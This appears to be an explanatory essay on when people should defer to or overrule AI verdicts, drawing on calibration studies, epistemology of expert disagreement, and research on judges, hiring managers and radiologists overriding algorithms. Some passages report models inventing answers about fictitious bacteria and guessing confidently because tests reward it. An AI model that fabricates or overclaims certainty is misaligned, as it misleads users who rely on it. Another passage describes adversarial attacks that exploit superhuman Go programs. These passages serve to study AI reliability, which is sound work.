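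The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. In random pairs of one conjecture the model solved and one it didn't, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. Someone deciding which problems to try could start with the highest estimates, while expecting far fewer successes than those estimates imply.

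Two features of this study limit what it shows about disagreements. The model was predicting whether it would find a proof, not judging an answer it had already given. It also used its own estimates to select the problems, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. The gap might have been smaller if someone else had chosen the problems.

Errors in a test can also make a model look more overconfident than it is. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 39% to 47% on the full set, and its calibration error fell from 40 to 32 points. Correcting the items removed some of the apparent overconfidence but left most of it.

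Unfamiliar questions aren't always difficult, since sometimes the right response is just to say "I don't know", but models differ widely in how well they handle them. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 57 models about 200 made-up bacterial species. The prompt explicitly allowed the models to answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models invented an answer 33.6% of the time, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

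Stated confidence can be useless when a question is built to mislead. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify a text by a teenager whose style didn't match the writer's age. In five of the six, confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. For three of the models, a user who double-checked only the low-confidence answers would have checked the ones that needed it less. The study used only one such item, so it shows this failure can happen but not how often.

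### Why training can reward confident guessing

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this training leads to false statements even if the text contains no errors. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can't work it out from other facts. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear in the text often. A user can therefore judge a model's reliability on rarely mentioned facts separately, though a model with web search may look some of them up.

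Later training is supposed to correct such errors, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of guessing correctly therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Developers who choose between models by accuracy alone will therefore favour the one that guesses.

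If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and no answer scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). That threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 points and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues explained equivalent scoring rules to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and gave them the SimpleQA questions. All four scored below zero with either penalty, so they would have done better by never answering. They were therefore right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered under the smaller penalty, and fewer than 90% under the larger one.

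Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained to please them learns to sound sure. Neither argument shows how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from these incentives. Training can also reduce overconfidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to report its confidence accurately removed many of its overconfident errors without making its reasoning less accurate. On one set of questions, strongly overconfident errors nearly disappeared, though some mistakes with moderate confidence remained.

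### The Go programs that amateurs could beat

A system can be far better than any human on average and still fail reliably in certain situations. The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. By 2022, a program called KataGo played much better than the best humans. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat it. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it lost to amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones.

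Human experts learned to use the trick without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs. More search didn't remove KataGo's weakness, since the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. If an amateur who knows the trick disagrees with KataGo about whether a ring of stones is in danger, KataGo's record in ordinary games is the wrong basis for judging who is right.

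KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others, and trained new attackers against each. The second repair alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often the new attackers won and how many positions the defending program searched per move.

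| Repair | New attack | Attacker's wins | Positions searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Another kind of ring | 81% | 512 |
| Different kind of network | Another kind of ring | 78% | 65,536 |

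The repairs did help. The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding new ones. More searching also helped in some cases. After nine rounds of training, the attacker that had won 81% of games won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, another ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 positions but 27% at 65,536. But none of the three repairs stopped attackers from finding new ways to win, and most of those still used rings that a human player can easily learn to handle.

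These positions came from a search for KataGo's weaknesses, so they hardly affect how far to trust it in an ordinary game. The AI's 90% record on leases comes from ones that nobody wrote to fool it. If a landlord tries fifty wordings of a penalty clause on the AI and keeps one that it misreads, that record is a poor guide to whether the AI is right about that clause.

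## May one reject a verdict because it seems obviously wrong?

Few users have detailed enough records to say how reliable an AI is on their particular question. Often their only objection to a verdict is that it looks absurd. Philosophers have a few standard examples of this situation. Elga would believe a good weather forecaster who predicted snow, but not one who was confident that it would rain eggplants. In a restaurant case of Christensen's, which Grundmann retells, five friends share a bill of €242 and one of them calculates that each owes €450. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes a lifelong course of 4,000 pills an hour.

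Most people would reject all three verdicts, however good the source's record. That seems to refute complete deference, and it is a particular problem for the preemption view. On that view, the doctor's word replaces all your own reasons on the matter, so you seem to have none left for refusing the pills.

### Why absurdity may not be a reason

Grundmann, who defends a limited preemption view, calls a verdict outrageous if it gives you a strong impression that it is false. You can still have this impression after seeing a proof that the verdict is true. For example, people tend to guess that if you add 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and hold it at an even height all the way round, its distance from the ground will be practically zero. The distance is 12 / 2π, or about 1.9 metres, which can still feel wrong after you have done the division.

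The Monty Hall puzzle has a similar effect. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it and offers the contestant a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet in experiments about 85% of people keep their first door. Many of them would find a mathematician's advice to switch absurd.

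Grundmann argues that the impression that an expert's verdict is obviously wrong isn't itself a reason to reject it. The impression comes from your own beliefs about the subject, and the verdict may have undercut those beliefs. Similarly, when Fred learns that a red light is shining on the widgets, he can't defend his belief that they are red by replying that they look extremely red. Grundmann also thinks the impression is especially misleading when the verdict comes from an expert, because experts' findings often conflict with what laypeople already believe and are hard to take in, and both can make a true claim feel false.

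He therefore advises looking for a reason that doesn't depend on the expert's own field. There are three main kinds:

- **Other people's judgments.** If doctors ever prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, you would have heard about it, so your doctor is probably alone in this view. Even laypeople can outweigh an expert if there are enough of them. Grundmann's example is 1,000 people who are each right slightly more than half the time and who all independently contradict an expert with a 90% record. On a yes/no question, the log-odds rule shows that 55 people with a 51% record would be enough.
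- **Logic and the meanings of words.** One person's share of a bill can't be larger than the bill.
- **Knowledge from another field.** Grundmann's forecaster predicts potatoes instead of eggplants. A tornado can lift objects and drop them elsewhere, but physics makes it very unlikely that it would pick up nothing but potatoes, which in any case grow underground.

These grounds are enough to reject six of the eight absurd verdicts that Grundmann examines. The other two come from the doctor and from a pastor who teaches that women are morally inferior to men. Grundmann accepts that a listener who lives in an isolated community and has never heard another expert could rationally believe either verdict, although the danger might justify seeing a second doctor before taking the pills.

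Lackey, who introduced the pastor example, finds this unacceptable. In her view, an expert's word is one piece of evidence, and everything the listener knows about actual men and women outweighs it. She also asks how a claim could seem absurd to someone once an authority's word has replaced their own reasons. Grundmann answers this well. The listener still has those reasons, and they still make the claim seem absurd, just as an optical illusion persists after you have measured the lines.

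Lackey's criticism of Zagzebski is harder to answer. Zagzebski says you may stop treating the doctor as an authority if you trust your belief about the pills more than your judgment that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey replies that comparing the two is just weighing evidence, which preemption was supposed to rule out. Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, because once an authority's judgment has replaced your own reasons, you can't use those reasons to dismiss the authority.

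Weighing the evidence easily justifies rejecting the forecast of falling eggplants. Suppose eggplants fall from the sky on one day in a billion, while a forecaster announces them on one day in a million because of a joke, a breakdown or a hacked screen. Even if she never missed a real fall, such an announcement would be about 1,000 times as likely to be false as true. Grundmann could accept this calculation too, since it requires no meteorology. He and Lackey disagree only when all the evidence against a verdict comes from the expert's own field. The user with the lease is usually in this position, because their objection to the AI's verdict rests on their own reading of the clauses.

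### What you know about yourself

Christensen explains some of these cases without relying on the disputed reasoning, as the Independence principle requires. If you and a friend have both divided the restaurant bill carefully on paper and checked the result, but still disagree, something odd has probably happened to one of you, and you can rule out more of the odd explanations for yourself than for your friend. Christensen points out that you could have worked out this argument before the bill arrived, so it doesn't assume that your answer is correct. He gives the same explanation for a friend who insists that 2 + 2 = 5 and is most likely teasing you.

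An example with invented figures shows when this works. Suppose the chance of something odd, such as a joke or a psychotic episode, is 1 in 1,000 for your friend and, given what you know about yourself, 1 in 10,000 for you. If careful checking has reduced ordinary slips to 1 in 100,000 for each of you, you are about 90% likely to be the one who is right. But if you each did the sum once in your head and slip 5% of the time, you are barely more than 50% likely to be right. What you know about yourself hardly helps in that case, because an ordinary slip is much more likely than a joke or a psychotic episode.

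Knowing that they are sober and sincere gives users less reason to trust themselves over an AI than over another person, because an AI's odd failures have causes other than drunkenness or joking, such as an incomplete file or mistaking the question for a familiar one. The biggest difference is how often sincere mistakes happen. A sober adult practically never believes that 2 + 2 = 5, so one who says it is probably teasing. AI systems do sometimes give absurd answers to easy questions with no joke involved, and researchers can measure how often. Users therefore need to compare that rate with their own rate of slips on the same kind of question. They can't rely on feeling clear-headed instead, because people usually feel clear-headed when they miscount.

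### How often the truth looks absurd

Grundmann is right that an impression of absurdity doesn't show that a verdict is false. But it can still be evidence, in the same way as a thermometer reading, if it occurs more often with wrong verdicts than with right ones. Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of questions, and 30% of its wrong answers look absurd to the user. Over 10,000 questions, the result depends on how many of its right answers look absurd too:

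| Share of right answers that look absurd | Absurd-looking and wrong | Absurd-looking and right | Chance that an absurd-looking verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | 95 | 61% |
| 5% | 150 | 475 | 24% |

In both rows, the impression that a verdict is absurd is evidence of a mistake, because it raises the chance of one above the initial 5%. Fred's widgets are different, because white widgets look as red as red ones under a red light, so looking red is no evidence that a widget is red. An absurd appearance is 30 times as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones in the first row, and 6 times as common in the second. Still, in the second row an absurd-looking verdict is about three times as likely to be right as wrong.

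If more than about 1.6% of the AI's right answers look absurd to the user, a verdict that looks absurd is probably right; if fewer do, it is probably wrong. The user therefore needs to know how often right answers in the field look absurd to them. Somebody counting the chairs in a room will almost never find the correct number absurd, while a newcomer to quantum mechanics may often find correct answers absurd. Leases are in between, since a clause can define an ordinary word such as "month" in an unexpected way.

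A user can estimate how often correct verdicts look absurd by marking which of 200 past verdicts look absurd before checking which were correct, since an answer may look less strange once the user knows it is true. If the system is right 95% of the time, about 190 of the verdicts will be correct. The user should expect to have marked about 2 of those if 1% of correct verdicts look absurd, or about 10 if 5% do. The share of wrong verdicts that look absurd is harder to estimate, because the sample will contain only about ten wrong verdicts.

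The AI's overall accuracy matters too. If the AI is wrong on only 1% of questions and the other figures stay as in the first row, the chance that an absurd-looking verdict is wrong falls from 61% to 23%. So a user who learned to distrust strange answers from an older system may reject too many from a better one.

If a question has more than two possible answers, a verdict that is probably wrong may still be more likely to be right than the user's own answer. In the first row, the AI is right in 39% of the cases where its verdict looks absurd. If the user is right in 70% of the remaining cases, the user's answer is correct 43% of the time overall, which is only slightly better than the AI. If the user is right in 60% of them, the figure falls to 37%, which is slightly worse. The user may then do best to accept neither answer yet.

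The same calculation applies to Grundmann's independent grounds. A specific reason to think a verdict impossible is much stronger evidence against it than a bare impression that it is wrong. Suppose 10% of the AI's wrong answers contain a plain impossibility, such as a share larger than the bill, and the user mistakenly sees one in only 1 of every 10,000 right answers. A verdict in which the user sees an impossibility is then wrong about 98% of the time.

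A verdict that looks sensible provides little reassurance. In the first row, 350 of the AI's 500 errors don't look absurd, so the chance of an error falls only from 5% to 3.6% when a verdict looks sensible.

### Correct answers that experts marked wrong

Experts in theoretical physics have recently found that AI answers they took for mistakes were right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, from specialists. Each problem would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, seemed to have got several wrong. When the researchers took these back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer was correct.

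Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The problem it missed, which no other model solved either, asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution relied partly on a play on words in the question. So when Astra and a specialist disagreed, Astra was right every time but one, even though the specialist had chosen the problem and worked out an answer in advance. Astra's answers weren't necessarily absurd, but a specialist with a worked solution has about as good a reason as anyone could to think a different answer is obviously wrong.

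When Chandra and colleagues turned off Astra's web search, it failed on three more problems, two of which it wrongly rejected as impossible to solve.

A larger audit supports the same conclusion. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 250 questions, drawn from four benchmarks, on which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. The model was at fault in only 12. In 95, its answer was correct and the grading was faulty. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. In the remaining 143, the question or the reference answer was defective, so the grade was not evidence about the model's performance.

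Most of the real errors in this audit did not look absurd. In one problem the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals, when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In another it took a minus sign from a published paper about a slightly different quantity. A reader would need to check the details to catch either mistake.

### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

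Strong models also fail on questions that most people find easy. According to *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could write complex fluid-dynamics simulations but couldn't work out whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones. It also got 127 × 82 wrong. Anyone who has counted the two ones and checked again can safely reject "odd", however good the model is at physics. A careful count of five digits is far more than 95% reliable, so the AI isn't more reliable than the user on this question.

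Other failures come from missing what a question is really about. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed, Gemini and DeepSeek models recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions with similar traps, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the others avoided it less than 30% of the time.

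Wu and colleagues kept rewriting their questions until a strong model failed, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. The models also often answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant fact separately. "Walk, it's only 50 metres" sounds like good advice, and a user who is thinking about the distance might accept it without noticing anything wrong. But a user who notices that the car has to be at the car wash to be washed has an excellent reason to reject the advice.

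Newer models do much better on easy questions, though they still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy to explain and that make a leading model look absurd when it fails. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of attempts, but they were less consistent across repeated attempts. The questions came in sets of four similar versions, and the chance of answering all four correctly four times each was 92.4% for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 80.5% for the fifth, Gemini 4 Carbon.

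Human raters also made mistakes. Working at their own pace with pen and paper, they correctly answered 90.8% of the 136 questions they tried from the final set. If errors are independent and a model is right 97% of the time, the model is about three times as likely as a single rater to be right when the two disagree. This comparison is rough because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four raters had answered correctly, which raises the human score, and that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, which lowers the models' scores. But it does show that people can get a question wrong even when it seems trivially easy to them.

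The average also obscures differences between kinds of question. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging an arrow's direction. People found pictures the easiest category and did worse on logic and on following exact rules, which the models handled best. A user who can plainly see four mugs where the AI reports five therefore has a fairly good reason to trust their eyes, especially after a second count. The same confidence would be riskier in a task such as listing all the capital letters in a sentence. When four raters tried that in an early version of the test, three left out a letter or added one.

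## Do people do better when they overrule a more accurate system?

The case for overriding a system is stronger when the user has information the system lacks. A user who counts four mugs where the AI reports five is working from the same picture as the AI. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the standard example of a user with extra information. A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but you know that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the better bet is that he will stay at home.

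### What makes a fact a broken leg

Meehl thought clinicians would be right to overrule a formula in such a case, but that they far too often believed they had found one. A broken leg is unusual evidence because anyone can check it, it almost settles the question, and it is too rare for the formula's designers to have included it. Clinicians more often relied on an impression of the patient, which is hard to check and may have little to do with the outcome.

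The formula gives odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go out. By Bayes' rule, a clue makes him more likely to stay in than go out only if it is more than nine times as common on evenings he stays in as on evenings he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that standard. But suppose you only noticed that he looked tired at lunch, which happens before 45% of his evenings in and 30% of his evenings out. That lowers the odds to 6 to 1, so he will still probably go out, and the formula's prediction is still the better one to follow even though it doesn't account for what you noticed. For the user with the lease, the side letter is strong evidence, like the broken leg, and a vague sense that the landlord seems relaxed is weak evidence, like the tired look.

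As with the plain leases, false exceptions quickly cancel the gain from real ones. If the formula makes 100 mistakes over 1,000 evenings, and ten of them involve a fact as decisive as a broken leg, someone who correctly overrules it all ten times will lose the whole benefit after about a dozen false exceptions.

### Bail judges and a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well judges choose when to overrule an algorithm. They studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. These judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home, and by law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as previous convictions and recommends release or detention. The judges also see facts that the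 algorithm ignores, such as signs of mental illness. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

These overrides are hard to check because nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges detained would have missed their court dates if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes we can observe. When Angelova and colleagues assumed the best and worst possible behaviour for the detained defendants, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

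The researchers got a better answer from the way the court assigns cases. Judges work in shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random, and some judges release nearly everyone. For each judge, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants against the share of defendants released. They extended the line to 100% to estimate how many defendants would have misbehaved if the judges had released them all. Repeating this for defendants below each risk score let them estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who was merely more lenient didn't count as less accurate.

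The overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13.5%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The judges seem to have detained people who were less risky than average, since 15.9% of the defendants they released misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released.

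The 90% figure is fairly precise, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, but the standard error of the 69% figure is 14 points. Both depend on extending the line beyond the data. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the outcomes most favourable to the judges for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each offence by its cost to society, which they did because judges might have cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others.

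### The judges who beat the algorithm

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't explain this well, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half. The correlation was 0.64 after allowing for noise.

Angelova and colleagues compared judges who were likely to beat the algorithm with judges who were likely to do worse. The better group lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, and the other group raised it by 3.5. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in the risk score in much the same way. Years of experience didn't distinguish them either, but former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

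The groups differed in how they used facts outside the score. For each group, the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the information the algorithm had. The better judges were more accurate than their model, so whatever else they considered helped them. The weaker judges were less accurate than theirs. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also harsher on defendants with an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict misconduct particularly well.

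They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts, although the earlier case gave almost no information about those people. The better judges showed no clear change.

Overriding less often doesn't necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants changed little. This may be because the judges gave up good overrides along with bad ones.

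### Managers who met the applicants

The bail judges usually decided from a written report, before speaking to the defendant. Hiring managers are more likely to have private information, because they interview applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a serious problem at these firms. Of the workers who had left, half did so within 99 days. After a firm introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

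The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions. In data on 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar scores. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something useful, the hires of those who made more exceptions should have stayed longer. The managers also didn't seem to be trading longer stays for higher productivity, since the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

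Selective labels arise here too, since a firm never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues compare workers hired by managers who make many exceptions with workers hired by managers who make few, so they need outcomes only for people who were hired. But their result is about managers' habits, so it can't show which exceptions were mistakes, and some may have been excellent. The data also leave out job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down will wrongly appear to have made exceptions.

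### Radiologists who moved towards the AI and gained nothing

People can also lose the benefit of a better system without rejecting it outright. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed 227 radiologists chest X-rays and varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray.

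Medical records would have had selective labels, because doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. The researchers therefore had five experienced chest specialists assess all 324 patients and treated their average opinion as the correct answer. Accuracy in this study means agreement with those specialists, who may sometimes all be wrong.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. They reduced accuracy when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent. Clinical history improved accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Someone who combined both sources perfectly would have outperformed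 86% of the radiologists.

The radiologists did move towards the AI's predictions, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that, in log odds, the radiologists gave their own assessment a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, where the correct weight for each is 1. A doctor who thinks there is a 20% chance that a mole is melanoma, and then gets a result that is nine times as likely if it is melanoma as if it isn't, should raise her estimate to 69%. With the radiologists' weights, she would raise it only to 34%.

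The radiologists' other mistake was to treat overlapping evidence as separate. The AI's prediction was based on the same X-ray they had examined, so it often reflected a shadow they had already taken into account. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a fairly rare condition at 30%. As new evidence, this would be a reason to worry. But it may be mildly reassuring to a radiologist who has already noticed a worrying shadow, because the AI's estimate took in the same shadow and was still only 30%. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

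This second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, explains how advice from an accurate system can do harm. It may move a person too far, or even in the wrong direction, whereas someone who only gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction and ends up better off than without it.

About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI's help, though not necessarily more accurate than the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but people who had a better idea of their own accuracy gained more. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction.

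The model in this experiment dates from 2019, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. But radiologists could easily make the same mistakes in weighing evidence from newer models, and giving a system too little weight does more harm as the system improves.

### Too little trust and too much

People underweight human advisers too. They typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, according to earlier research cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). The user with the lease starts with a credence of 30% that the tenant must pay, and the AI's is 90%. Moving a third of the way would take the user to 50%, but the two records support 79%.

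Seeing a system make a mistake can lead people to rely on it even less. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reaction "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten leases, so a user who gives up on it after the first mistake will probably do so within those ten. If the user is right 70% of the time, they have a 97% chance of making at least one mistake in the same ten leases.

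People can also follow AI advice too readily. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* describes an experiment in which the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers offered no reward for accuracy, people with access to the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they knew or could have worked out. When accuracy earned a reward, participants asked for advice less, overrode it more often and answered more accurately. Overriding helped because the system was less accurate than they were, so this result doesn't support overriding a system with a better record.

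### How often rejections of AI advice are right

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides the most direct measure of how often people are right when they overrule an AI. In its preregistered experiment, the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants rejected its advice on 30.5% of trials, and most of the advice they rejected was correct.

| Share of all trials | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
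|---|---|---|---|
| Participant followed the advice | 54.2% | 15.3% | 69.5% |
| Participant rejected the advice | 20.8% | 9.7% | 30.5% |

When participants rejected the AI's advice, it was wrong only 32% of the time. Counting rejections of wrong advice as correct decisions, participants decided correctly in about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

Participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so a rejection was some evidence that the AI had made a mistake. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so to break even they would have had to reject wrong advice at three times the rate of correct advice. They rejected it at only 1.4 times the rate. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the ratio would have to be nine, the same strength a clue needs to overturn the cinema formula. Overruling a system successfully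 therefore gets harder as the system improves, even if people remain just as good at spotting errors.

The experiment also tested more detailed presentations of the advice, including explanations in ordinary language. These changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. When a presentation led people to follow the advice more often, they made more correct decisions only because the AI was usually right.

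These figures cover all trials, and don't show what participants would have answered without the AI. Where a dataset includes people's initial answers, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed, and calculates separately how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice. It argues for combining independent human and AI judgments instead of showing people the AI's advice and leaving them to weigh it.

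### When this case seems to be an exception

Users who think a case is an exception can estimate their chance of being right from the record of people who have thought so before. Most of the bail judges who overruled the algorithm would have done better to follow it, and about two thirds of the rejections in the 2026 experiment were mistaken. The impression that a case is special is therefore a poor reason to overrule the AI. The user needs a specific fact that the AI lacked, that somebody else could check, and that would be far more likely if the AI were wrong than if it were right.

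It helps to write such facts down before seeing the AI's answer. The user would have noted the side letter anyway, because it obviously matters. If the landlord's relaxed attitude starts to seem important only after seeing the AI's "no", the user is probably looking for a reason to disagree. Recent events deserve particular suspicion, because a user who has just read about a chatbot's disastrous legal advice is in much the same position as a judge who has just heard a violent case.

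Some people override well, but the bail study suggests that they can't tell this from their experience or from how often they disagree with the system, so they need a record of their overrides. The user could write down their own answer for each lease before consulting the AI, note when they overrule it, and later check who was right. Getting six or fewer right out of 20 overrides would be a good reason to stop, because someone whose overrides were right half the time in the long run would score that low only about 6% of the time.

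Selective labels can distort this private record as well. If the user decides that the tenant may leave early, and the tenant leaves, the landlord's response may show whether the user was right. But if the user decides that the tenant must stay or pay, the tenant stays, and nobody finds out whether leaving would have been free. The user can avoid this problem as the radiology researchers did, by asking a specialist lawyer to read a random sample of the disputed leases, whether or not the tenant left.

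## How much does it add when other people or other models agree?

Suppose a user says the tenant may leave a lease, the AI says no, and a second AI that is also right on 90% of leases agrees with the first. If all three make their mistakes independently, the chance that the tenant must pay rises from 79% to 97%. If the second AI is just the first one under another brand name, the chance stays at 79%, and most second opinions fall between these two cases.

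### When a second opinion is evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as accurate as the guru, but once you have heard the guru's opinion, hearing the same from a thousand followers tells you nothing more. Bayes' rule shows why. If X has told you that a claim H is true and Y then agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds on H by

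P(Y agrees | X says H, and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X says H, and H is false)

Y's agreement with X is evidence that X is right only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between Y's chance of agreeing when X is right and its chance of agreeing when X is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y goes along with X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right. Two sources are conditionally independent if, once you know the truth, knowing one's answer doesn't help you predict the other's. Goldman points out that a second opinion can add something without being fully independent in this sense.

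Suppose the user and the AI disagree, leaving the user with a 21% credence that the tenant may leave. A friend then sides with the user. If the friend repeats 80% of what the user says, right or wrong, the credence stays at 21%. If the friend listens to the user's reasoning and accepts 80% of the user's correct readings but only 50% of the incorrect ones, it rises to 29%. If the friend reads the lease alone and is right 70% of the time, it rises to 38%.

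Jennifer Lackey replies that an opinion can depend on another and still add to it. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give another, which Chad copied from Beth. Lackey thinks Chad's answer still counts for something if he checked Beth's work or copied from her because he had reason to think she was good at logic. If he copied blindly, he isn't reasoning well enough to be a peer, so we can ignore him without any special rule about dependence. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, also denies that Goldman's principle holds in general.

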